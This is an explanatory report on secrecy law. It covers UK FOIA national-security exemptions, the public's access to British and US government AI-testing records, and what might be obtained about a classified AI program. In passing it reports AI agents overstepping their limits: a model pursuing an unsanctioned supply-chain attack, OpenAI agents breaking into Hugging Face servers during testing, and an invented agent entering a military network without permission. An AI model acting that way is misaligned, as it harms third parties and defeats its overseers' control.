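Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a British public authority for information. Parliament left MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the electronic eavesdropping agency, off the list of public authorities, so a request to them has no legal effect. Section 23 of the act also lets other public bodies, such as ministries and police forces, withhold anything that came, directly or indirectly, from one of 15 listed bodies, or that "relates to" one of them. The 15 include the three agencies, the special forces, the National Crime Agency and the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies.

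Section 23 is an absolute exemption, so nobody weighs the public interest in disclosure. Nobody has to show that disclosure would do harm either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on complaints about refusals, says in its guidance *Section 23* that the information only needs to come from a listed body or have some link to its activities. In principle, the Home Office could refuse to release even trivial information that came from MI5.

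Authorities can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information, much like an American Glomar response. The ICO imagines a request to the Home Office about MI5's investigation of a Mr X. "Yes" would reveal the investigation, and "no" would reveal that MI5 isn't interested in him, so the Home Office may give neither answer. But the refusal has to be believable. The Cabinet Office could refuse this way if asked about a plot to assassinate a politician, but a parish council couldn't, because no one would expect it to know about one.

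Section 24 covers other information that the government needs to keep secret to protect national security. It is a qualified exemption, so an authority must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. American judges don't take that second step under Exemption 1. Requesters still find it hard to win, because tribunals treat the interest in national security as substantial and look for a compelling interest in disclosure. The Upper Tribunal's *FCDO v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others (Sections 23 and 24)* (2021) sets out these principles.

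A complaint can still get part of a document released. Someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for a report connected with the 2024 general election, and the department withheld all of it under section 24. While the ICO was investigating, DSIT released the report with redactions, which the ICO (2025) then allowed.

A minister can strengthen either exemption by signing a certificate. Under section 23 it is conclusive proof that the information came from or relates to a listed body, and under section 24 it proves that national security requires the exemption. A section 24 certificate may describe the information in general terms and cover information that doesn't exist yet. The requester can appeal to a tribunal, but the tribunal can quash a section 24 certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it.

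Without a certificate, a refused requester normally asks the authority to reconsider and then complains to the ICO for free. The requester can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal and, on points of law, to the Upper Tribunal. The ICO can order an authority to hand over the disputed information, but in section 23 cases it may accept a written explanation from a senior official who has read the information.

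### Advice on a drone strike

On August 21, 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. Two other fighters died with him, including another Briton, Ruhul Amin. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament on September 7 that Britain had acted in self-defense. He acknowledged that Britain had not previously, in modern times, carried out such a strike in a country where it wasn't at war. He said the attorney general had confirmed there was a legal basis for the strike, but he would not publish the advice.

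Within two days, Ms. Ahmed had asked for the advice on behalf of Rights Watch (UK), an advocacy group, and a journalist, Ms. Corderoy, had asked for the attorney general's correspondence about approving the strike. The Cabinet Office and the Attorney General's Office refused, citing section 23 and two qualified exemptions, one for advice from the government's senior lawyers and one for confidential legal advice generally. The ICO (2016) upheld the refusals on the basis of an official assurance, without reading the advice.

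In *Corderoy and Ahmed v Information Commissioner, Attorney-General and Cabinet Office* (2017), the Upper Tribunal separated the government's policy from the decisions that put it into effect. Ministers had decided that a drone strike of this kind could be lawful in certain circumstances. The defense secretary then authorized this strike, and the military carried it out. Intelligence agencies supplied information at every stage, but they didn't make the policy.

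The tribunal concluded that the legal reasoning behind the policy could be written out without the intelligence about Khan. The act gives a right to information rather than to documents, so an authority can extract the reasoning from a secret file. The reasoning still related to the agencies in the ordinary sense of the words, because their staff needed to know what was lawful. But the tribunal held that Parliament hadn't meant section 23 to cover it, since the public had the same interest in whether government policy was legal.

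The extracted reasoning therefore fell under the two qualified exemptions, and the requesters lost when the judges weighed the public interest. The judges accepted that the strike was a new departure and raised serious human rights issues. They thought people could debate its legality without the advice, because Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had published a detailed report on the policy in 2016. This reasoning is the weakest part of the ruling, because the committee had been disappointed by how little the government told it, so its report is doubtful evidence that the public already knew enough.

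The tribunal also criticized the ICO for accepting the assurance, which in effect let the two offices rule on their own refusals. The assurance was a particularly poor substitute for reading the advice because the offices had reached different conclusions about section 23.

### How far section 23 reaches

The requesters' partial victory on section 23 lasted about three years. In the Upper Tribunal's *Commissioner of the Police of the Metropolis v 1. The Information Commissioner* (2021), Judge Markus held that the Corderoy panel had erred in law. She ruled that once information relates to a listed body, a tribunal shouldn't go on to ask whether Parliament meant a qualified exemption to apply instead. An authority must still consider separating out passages whose connection with the agencies is too remote. The Corderoy judges had accepted that the legal reasoning related to the agencies, so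 section 23 would probably have covered it under the later ruling. The ICO's guidance nevertheless presents the Corderoy reasoning as an example to follow and doesn't mention the later decision.

Markus was ruling on a request by Martin Rosenbaum for police files on the National Front, a far-right party, from 1974, 1975 and 1983. The files, if they existed, would have belonged to Special Branch, a police unit that worked closely with MI5. London's Metropolitan Police refused to confirm or deny having any. Former officers had already described the surveillance in a BBC documentary that the police had helped to research, but the judge held that this made no difference without official confirmation. Special Branch wasn't on the section 23 list, but it was enough that a yes or no would reveal whether MI5 had been involved.

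Lawyers at Panopticon, a blog on information law, concluded in *FOIA and security bodies* (2021) that section 23 is "very wide indeed".

The two national security exemptions can't both apply to the same information, so citing section 23 alone reveals that an agency was involved, and citing section 24 alone reveals that none was. The Foreign Office cited both when it refused three requesters, and wouldn't say which one it was relying on. One request concerned Abdul-Hakim Belhaj and Fatima Boudchar, who were tortured in Libya after an abduction for which Britain later apologized. The others were for old files on Italian politics in 1947 and on the Soviet spy Guy Burgess.

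The requesters argued that the act obliges an authority to "specify" its exemption, and that naming a dummy alongside the real one doesn't do that. The First-tier Tribunal agreed in December 2020. In October 2021 the Upper Tribunal sided with the Foreign Office, reasoning that Parliament had wanted to keep the agencies' involvement hidden. Requesters therefore can't tell whether the public interest counts at all, and any argument they prepare about it may be useless because the real ground was section 23.

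Section 23 still applies to records held by the National Archives once they are 20 years old, but it becomes subject to the public interest test. One of the three requesters, the biographer Andrew Lownie, fought a separate case over another archive file. Officials agreed to release about 30 redacted pages after the First-tier Tribunal told them to explain in detail how their exemptions applied (the Upper Tribunal's *AL v ICO, The FCO and The National Archives* (2020)).

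### Where the AI Security Institute falls

The act covers only one of Britain's two main public bodies for AI and cyber risks. It doesn't cover the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and section 23 protects the centre's information when other offices hold it. The AI Security Institute isn't on the section 23 list and belongs to an ordinary government department, so people can ask for its records. In June 2026 its page on the government website placed it in the Cabinet Office, while its own site puts it in DSIT, but both departments have to answer requests.

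Most published requests about the institute or its department concern administration. In September 2024 someone asked how the institute had chosen guests for a conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and gave some of the information, and a follow-up produced more in October. Another requester asked about advisers' conflicts of interest, and in response DSIT published one adviser's declaration. There seems to be no public answer to a request for the institute's tests of a particular model.

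People have learned more from what the institute chooses to publish. In May 2024 it wouldn't say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It now names some of them, even when the news is awkward. On October 23, 2026, the AI Security Institute published a post about an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one made through software the target relies on). No law required the post, and the institute chose what went into it.

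Suppose someone asks for the institute's full report on how well a model breaks into computer networks. If GCHQ supplied part of the test, section 23 covers that part. If the institute only sent GCHQ the finished report, the answer is less clear. In a 2015 case that the Corderoy judges quoted, the tribunal thought information supplied to an agency for its work was highly likely to relate to that agency. But it accepted that a document doesn't become exempt merely because someone sends it to an agency, and discussed the example of a thesis that the Foreign Office had obtained for its own purposes and later passed on.

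This could matter often, because the UK government says the institute's findings feed into its daily work with "national security partners". The institute would have a good case for withholding the copy it sent to GCHQ but a weaker one for withholding its own copy. It could also cite sections 23 and 24 together to hide whether GCHQ had any part in the test. Even a report unrelated to the agencies might contain a developer's trade secrets or information given in confidence, which the act exempts separately.

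Parliament could also add the institute to the section 23 list, as it did with the National Crime Agency. The exemption would then protect anything about the institute in any department's files, including ministers' discussions of its budget.

### Five other laws

| Country | Are the intelligence agencies covered? | Main test for withholding security information | Who reviews a refusal | When old records open |
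|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | None if it relates to a listed body; otherwise national security need, weighed against the public interest | ICO, then tribunals | From 20 years, the public interest counts even under section 23 |
| Australia | No | For other bodies, whether release could reasonably be expected to damage security | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | 20 years, with exemptions |
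| Canada | Yes | Whether release could reasonably be expected to injure defense, foreign relations or security work | Information Commissioner, then the Federal Court | No fixed age |
| New Zealand | Yes | Whether release would be likely to prejudice security or defense | Ombudsman | About 25 years, when agencies normally transfer records and decide on access |
| Germany | No | For other bodies, whether release could harm security, or whether the information is classified | Federal commissioner (advice only) and administrative courts | Generally 30 years, with longer limits for some secret records |
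| United States | Yes | Whether officials reasonably expect damage to national security | Federal courts | 25 years, with exemptions |

Australia's exclusion also covers documents held by other departments, but only if they originated with an intelligence agency or came from one. Unlike Britain's, it doesn't cover documents that merely relate to an agency. The exclusion doesn't apply to requests under the archives law, so Australians can ask for the domestic security service's files once they are 20 years old, and the agency has to justify its redactions.

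Germany's information law gives the public no right to information from the intelligence services. But in 2013 the Federal Administrative Court held that the constitution's guarantee of press freedom lets journalists demand specific facts from the foreign intelligence service. Journalists get answers rather than documents, and the service can refuse if its interest in secrecy is stronger.

In Canada, anyone entitled to request government records can request them from the security service or the signals intelligence agency. These agencies must generally withhold information that a foreign government gave them in confidence, unless that government agrees to its release. For their own secrets, they must consider whether disclosure could do harm.

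New Zealand's Official Information Act of 1982 covers both of its intelligence agencies. An agency can refuse a request without weighing the public interest if release would be likely to prejudice security, whereas section 24 of the British act requires that weighing. New Zealand's agencies can also protect information that other governments supplied in confidence, and refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The Ombudsman investigates complaints and can recommend release, unless the prime minister certifies that release would be likely to harm security. Still, New Zealand officials have to consider whether releasing a particular record would do harm, which British officials do not have to do under section 23.

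### A proposed standard

In June 2013, a group of 22 organizations and academic centers published the Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information, better known as the Tshwane Principles after the South African city where the drafters finished them. The drafters consulted more than 500 experts from over 70 countries.

Under the principles, no public body may be wholly exempt from disclosure rules, including the intelligence agencies. A government may not withhold information just because a particular agency or a foreign state produced it. It must show that release would cause a real and identifiable risk of significant harm to a legitimate national security interest, and it may not classify anything indefinitely. The principles also include a strong presumption in favor of releasing some information, such as surveillance laws and evidence of serious human rights abuses.

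The principles are not binding, but the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed them in October 2013 and urged member states to take them into account. Britain and Germany, both members, still exempt their security agencies from their freedom of information laws.

### Does secrecy need an absolute exemption?

The best argument for section 23 is certainty. An MI5 officer who sends a warning to a police force knows that no tribunal will later decide whether the public interest favours disclosing it. Judge Markus made a similar argument, writing that Parliament had made the exemption broad so that the agencies could work freely with other bodies. Allies want certainty too, because they can't control the risk they take when they share a secret.

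New Zealand has kept its place for decades in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, without an absolute exemption for its agencies. This is serious evidence against the argument that allies require one. New Zealand's law instead protects the allies' information, and Canada has a similar rule. The United States, the partnership's largest member, lets people sue the CIA for records. An ally may reasonably insist on a veto over its own secrets, but it has much less reason to care whether British officials can withhold an old British file on Italian politics.

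New Zealand's experience shows that its agencies can operate under a harm test, though not that they release much. A British agency might fear that a judge would misjudge the harm and order the release of something dangerous. American judges can order releases but seldom do, so such orders would probably be rare in Britain too. A harm test would probably lead British agencies to disclose few real secrets, but their officials would have to spend time explaining refusals that they can now make without giving a reason.

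## What has the public obtained about US government testing of AI models?

The public has obtained very little information about US government testing of AI models, and most of it came from leaks. In 2026 the White House set up a system for reviewing the most advanced AI models before their release, and officials reportedly told the government's testing center to stop publishing its results. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a FOIA request for the system's rules and then sued. The government found 30 records and withheld all of them, but its list of those records gives outsiders some official evidence of how the system works.

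### The center that published its tests

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models before companies release them. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then. Until June, it also published assessments of what models could do and how they compared with one another. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out President Trump's executive order of June 2.

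The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. But the instruction fits other events that spring. In April the White House asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Officials also had the center take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The same week as the order, the White House published a national security memorandum whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center.

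The halt affected what outsiders could read, but the center kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, asked for the center to have more money and responsibility. Analysts told the Journal that security agencies were unlikely to share findings with the public and other researchers the way the center had.

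Anyone can still request the unpublished assessments from the Commerce Department under FOIA. The earlier publications might help a requester a little, since the department would have to explain why releasing a kind of report it used to post online is now dangerous.

### What the order set up

According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order of June 2 gave agencies three tasks:

- Within 30 days, form a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies find and fix software vulnerabilities together.
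- Within 60 days, create the classified benchmarks that decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Within 60 days, write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model. "Trusted partners" would then get the model before the general public.

The government used its power over releases before it had written the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended access worldwide to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government first let a group of trusted partners that it did not name use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted, without any public order. Protect Democracy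 took the ninety-minute deadline from a complaint that another company, Legion LegalTech, filed against the government in June.

The White House next announced the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on July 14. It said in a short press release that the program had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities from many industries, but it did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal basis. One official did reveal that GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to lapse on September 30, and the official said that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the law to support a program whose terms it had not seen.

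### The framework that only companies saw

Agencies finished the voluntary framework around August 1. Under the order, the framework is supposed to set out how the government will protect a model while it has access, including rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and theft by insiders, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with a few companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details.

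Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people the White House had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, with no single office in charge. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition, and leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Company employees would reportedly also face limits on using their own model during the 30 days. Nobody outside knows who the trusted partners are, or whether foreign governments can be among them. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

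An unnamed White House official explained the decision not to publish by telling Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* adds that the White House wants to keep parts of the evaluation secret because national security tests could contain classified information.

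The official is right that the order does not require publication, and agencies don't have to publish every unclassified record. But an agency needs an exemption to refuse a FOIA request, and a record's being unclassified is not an exemption. The point about tests is reasonable for the benchmarks themselves, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to look harmless on them. It is much weaker for the program's legal basis or its procedure for choosing partners.

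Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining a voluntary program. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not sign up for a review they knew so little about. Semafor also reported that in September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

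### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six kinds of records. For both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, it covers the terms, the companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority.

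It did not ask for test results, and it told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. So even if it won everything it asked for, the public would not learn how any model had scored.

Protect Democracy was lucky that the cyber director's office held the papers. That office is part of the Executive Office of the President but accepts FOIA requests, whereas the National Security Council is not subject to FOIA. The cyber director's office was new to handling such requests, though, and had published its proposed FOIA rules, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), only in March.

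Requesters can ask an agency to move their request to the front of the queue if their main activity is informing the public and the subject is urgent. The agency has ten days to decide. On August 17 the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed. The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request by another route, and the other two agencies did not answer. Protect Democracy sued all four in Washington on September 1, three days before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days expired for three of them. It could sue this early because FOIA allows a separate suit over an agency's failure to speed up a request.

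Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld. Judges seldom issue such orders in FOIA cases, but the memorandum cites several. In 2006, for example, a judge set a deadline for documents on the legal justification for President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, so that the records could inform hearings in Congress.

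The plaintiffs argued that the records would soon lose their value because Congress was about to vote on the 2015 law and developers release new models every few weeks or months, each under rules the public can't see. They also warned of favoritism, since a company that doesn't get early access to a model can't find out why. The August request cited press reports about companies' donations to President Trump's political causes, but Protect Democracy offered no evidence that money had influenced a particular decision.

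Their complaint also compared the government's disclosures with the industry's. In July, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the attack, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company benefits from explaining an accident that is already public. Still, the plaintiffs have a point that outside researchers can't tell whether the government's review would catch a similar failure.

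The two sides then reached an agreement, set out in a joint report to the court on September 15. Protect Democracy dropped its broader request for every company that had joined or that officials had considered, and narrowed its request to four kinds of records: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies and released nothing, despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The answer took 12 weeks, which is quick for FOIA, probably in part because of the lawsuit.

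### Thirty records, sixty pages

*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's letter and Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy has posted. The article appeared on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits and legislation.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
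| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with a discussion of legal authorities | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies (emails and one Commerce Department letter) identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government also claims that it can't separate and release any part of these pages. Of the four exemptions, only Exemption 1 requires the information to be classified.

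### Exemption 5: advice and the president's papers

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government relies on three legal privileges here:

- The deliberative process privilege protects drafts and recommendations that come before a decision, so that officials can give candid advice. It generally doesn't protect the decision itself, and it ends when a record is 25 years old.
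- Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice to an agency.
- The presidential communications privilege protects what the president and close White House advisers write, receive or ask for when making decisions. Unlike the deliberative process privilege, it can cover final documents and plain facts.

The government has a fairly easy case for withholding the May 24 draft order, because the draft was written nine days before the president signed the final version and includes a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice.

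Withholding the framework is harder to defend under Exemption 5. If officials finished it by August 1, it is no longer a proposal, although Forlini (2026) described the text that companies reviewed on August 4 as a "current draft". Officials also shared at least its contents with companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 did not cover an agency's exchanges with outsiders pursuing their own interests, and AI developers negotiating the terms of a review seem to be in a similar position. The government can answer that discussing a document with companies is different from giving them a copy, and it isn't clear which happened.

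The presidential communications privilege is the government's best chance of keeping the records secret. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that in November the department claimed the same three privileges when it refused to release the legal memo that had cleared President Trump to accept a jet from Qatar. It had first estimated that processing the request would take 620 days. In another suit this fall, over a memo on military strikes against boats, a judge rejected the government's claims of attorney-client and deliberative process privilege but was still considering the presidential communications claim.

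In the jet case, an anonymous White House official told the Los Angeles Times that keeping memos from cabinet secretaries to the president secret was "standard procedure" (*Trump administration invokes executive privilege to avoid turning over Qatari Air Force*, 2026). Agencies have claimed Exemption 5 for longer documents too. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, three departments had withheld in full the strategic plans they sent to the White House under an order from President Biden.

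The privilege has limits, however. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the State Department to release an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed, because officials had circulated it well beyond his close advisers. A framework written for companies to follow has presumably circulated even more widely.

### Exemption 4: the companies' secrets

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else, such as a company. Until 2019, most courts let agencies withhold such information only if disclosing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future.

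That changed after a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the government how much money individual stores took in from food stamps. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test, so a company no longer has to show that disclosure would do it substantial harm. Commercial information is now confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. The outcome therefore depends largely on how the company itself treats the information.

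The government says the trusted partners' names derive from confidential customer lists that were sent to the cyber director's office for national security purposes. Many companies do keep their customer lists secret, and the framework may have included a promise of secrecy. But the 28 messages also show which customers the government cleared, and the companies did not supply that information. A judge could reasonably treat the names as the companies' information and the clearance as the government's own decision. The government's claim would also be weaker for any partner that had already announced its early access.

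If the claim holds, Exemption 4 will hide much of the program, since the government learns about AI models mainly from the companies that build them.

### Is the framework classified after all?

In August a White House official referred to the framework as unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified records. Perhaps the seven pages mention the classified threshold for covered models and the official meant that the rest was unclassified, but then it is hard to see why the office can't release the rest. Or perhaps officials classified the document after Protect Democracy requested it, as the rules sometimes allow.

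The letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". President Obama's order has no "grave damage" level; it uses "serious" damage for Secret and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret. The wording may just be careless drafting, but a judge might want to know the document's classification level, who chose it and when. The answers also matter for the August meetings, because anyone who saw a classified document there should have had a clearance.

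Releasing the partners' names could plausibly cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service knew which organizations had early access to a model with strong hacking skills, it would know where to try to steal the model. The same argument could apply to some of the framework's security rules, but hardly to its legal basis.

The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which GOLD EAGLE also depends on. The act protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. A customer list doesn't fit that description well, and a framework the government wrote itself fits even less. The letter may explain the connection in more detail than Bot Mutiny's summary does.

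### What the list gave away

The index contains a few details that the White House had declined to provide. The framework is seven pages long, which is short for a document meant to cover topics ranging from insider threats to intellectual property.

In 28 messages between June 25 and September 17, officials told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance. The first came while the export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, five weeks before the framework was final. The messages show that the government was deciding who could use unreleased models before it had finished writing the rules, and that it continued to do so afterward. They don't show how many partners or models were involved, since one email could name fifty customers and several could concern the same model.

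The stated reason for withholding the messages also shows roughly how the selection works. Somebody, presumably the developer, submits a list of customers, and the government replies with the names it has cleared. The public doesn't know how many names officials reject or what criteria they use.

The government pointed to only one record, the draft of May 24, on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That will not reassure Protect Democracy, which had complained that the government named no statute behind either program. A legal opinion may still exist, because the search covered only the narrowed request and the suit doesn't include the Justice Department, whose Office of Legal Counsel would probably have written any such opinion.

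The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. Either the AI companies joined without written terms, or the four agencies did not find them. Protect Democracy did not send requests to the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon, which both helped launch the program.

### Other requests about government AI

Earlier requesters have had some success in obtaining information about the government's plans for AI, though not about its tests. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study the military and security uses of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued because the commission did not consider itself bound by FOIA. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden, who later set the schedule for the *Thresher* papers, ruled that FOIA did apply, so the commission had to process the group's request. The commission was an advisory body and did not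 test models or decide who could use them.

Protect Democracy's case now depends on whether the exemptions apply. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by November 6. The judge could settle much of the argument over the seven-page framework by reading it in chambers.

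## What could the public learn about a classified AI program?

The public could probably learn that the program exists and roughly how big it is, and obtain some heavily redacted pages after a few years of litigation. The program's test results, the causes of its accidents and the reasons for its risk decisions would probably stay secret for at least ten years, and quite possibly until the 2050s.

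No court seems to have ruled on a request for an AI model's classified test results, so any forecast has to be based on how the same rules have worked for other secrets. Protect Democracy brought the nearest case, but it didn't ask for test results. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group received 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The refusal followed in October.

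### Three invented documents

Suppose the Defense Department runs a classified AI program in 2027 and files three documents about it:

- A capability report on how well a model breaks into computer networks, and which kinds of network defeat it.
- An incident report on an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that entered a military network it had no permission to use.
- A risk memo in which a senior official accepts that this could happen again and lets the program continue, because a rival country seems close behind.

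A researcher requests all three documents in January 2028, and the table estimates what she would get. The documents are invented, and the estimates are this report's own inferences from earlier cases. They assume the current classification order stays in force and the documents contain no nuclear weapons data. The last column rates confidence first in the ground for refusal, then in the date.

| Document | Route | Likely ground for refusal | Earliest release | Confidence (ground / date) |
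|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report | FOIA suit | Exemption 1; Exemption 4 for the developer's own data | 2030 to 2034, without the scores | High / moderate |
| Capability report | Declassification review | Still properly classified | 2039 to 2047 | High / low |
| Capability report | 25-year rule | Approved exemption for weapons technology or weak points of systems | End of 2052, or 2077 if exempt | Moderate / moderate |
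| Capability report | Published statistics | None needed, since no law seems to require a figure | 2029, as a count of models tested | High / low |
| Incident report | FOIA suit | Exemption 1; Exemption 5 for witness statements and advice | 2030 to 2034, without the cause | High / moderate |
| Incident report | Declassification review | The weakness still exists | 2039 to 2047 | Moderate / low |
| Incident report | 25-year rule | Approved exemption for current weak points | End of 2052 | Low / moderate |
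| Incident report | Published statistics | None needed | 2029, as a count of incidents | High / low |
| Risk memo | FOIA suit | Exemptions 1 and 5 | 2030 to 2034 for a few sentences, otherwise 2052 | High / low |
| Risk memo | Declassification review | Still classified, or written in the White House | 2039 to 2047 | Moderate / low |
| Risk memo | 25-year rule | Approved exemption for intelligence sources that it cites | End of 2052 | Low / moderate |
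| Risk memo | Published statistics | None needed | 2029, as a count of risks accepted | High / low |

The FOIA dates are based on two lawsuits. The law firm that sought the Commerce Department's proposals on a Chinese chipmaker lost its case about two and a half years after its request, and the ACLU's drone case against the CIA took more than six years. The dates for declassification review assume that the agency takes 18 months to refuse twice and that the appeal then waits in the ISCAP queue for 10 to 18 years, as some have. An agency could instead release a document at the first request, in which case the researcher might have it by 2029.

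The 25-year dates come from the Obama administration's order, though processing the pages might take much longer. The entry for statistics is the most speculative. The government published its first surveillance report a year after the Snowden leaks, so a similar uproar in 2028 might lead it to publish a figure in 2029.

All of this could go faster if the official who first classified the documents chose an early declassification date. According to the Congressional Research Service, that official can set a date up to 25 years away. An official who can't settle on a date less than ten years away is supposed to choose ten years, which would be 2037 for these documents, unless the information is sensitive enough to need longer. Another official could later extend the period.

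The researcher is most likely to obtain the incident report, though not soon. As in *Reynolds*, a judge in 2031 would probably accept an official's word that describing the agent's error would show an enemy how to cause it again. By 2045 the model would be long out of use, and the ISCAP members would probably see little left to protect.

The public would probably care most about the risk memo, because it shows who accepted the danger and why. Very little of that would help an enemy, but the memo would also have to describe the danger, so the agency could claim that the reasons can't be separated from the secrets. FOIA's Exemption 5 generally doesn't protect a final decision, so a judge might order the release of the sentence stating the decision. If the memo came from the White House staff, the researcher couldn't request a declassification review while that president was in office. She also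 couldn't pursue a review and a lawsuit at the same time.

Under the Obama administration's order, an outsider would also have to identify each document, so she would need to know that it exists. She might guess that a program produces capability reports, but she would be unlikely to know about an unannounced incident or a memo that followed it.

### Records that the government doesn't hold

Private companies build most advanced AI models, which may put some of the best evidence beyond FOIA. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), requesters wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The agency that funded the study had a right to obtain the data but had never done so. The Supreme Court held that data a private organization generates, owns and possesses are not "agency records", so the requesters could not get them through FOIA.

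A contractor could test a model for the Pentagon, show officials the results on its own screen and keep the files. The results could be classified and still not be agency records, because the agency never took a copy. An agency that wanted to avoid FOIA would therefore have a reason to leave the files with the company.

Some contractor records are still open to request. Since 2007, FOIA has covered records that a contractor keeps for an agency for records management, and a contract can make the test data government property. An official who accepts a risk presumably needs a written report to cite, and that report would be an agency record. Declassification review may reach further than FOIA, since the executive order applies it to "all information classified" and doesn't mention agency records, though nobody seems to have tried it with a contractor's files.

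It is unclear whether a model itself is a record under FOIA. An old Justice Department guide to the law cites one court that treated a film about tuna fishing as a record, and another that ruled the rifle and bullet fragments from the Kennedy assassination were not records because they contained no information in language or other symbols. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are symbols of a kind, so they look more like the film than the rifle, even though nobody can read them like a report. The question would rarely matter, because an agency could withhold the weights as classified or as the developer's trade secret. It would have good reason to, since anyone who had the weights could run the model.

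Logs of what an agent did are much more useful to an outsider, because they would show whether an incident report is accurate. They are also enormous. OpenAI is using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for possible cases of its agents acting against their users' intentions, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No FOIA office could run a search like that. Agencies may not keep the logs either, since an archivist might well decide that only the report has permanent value.

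### Extra layers of secrecy

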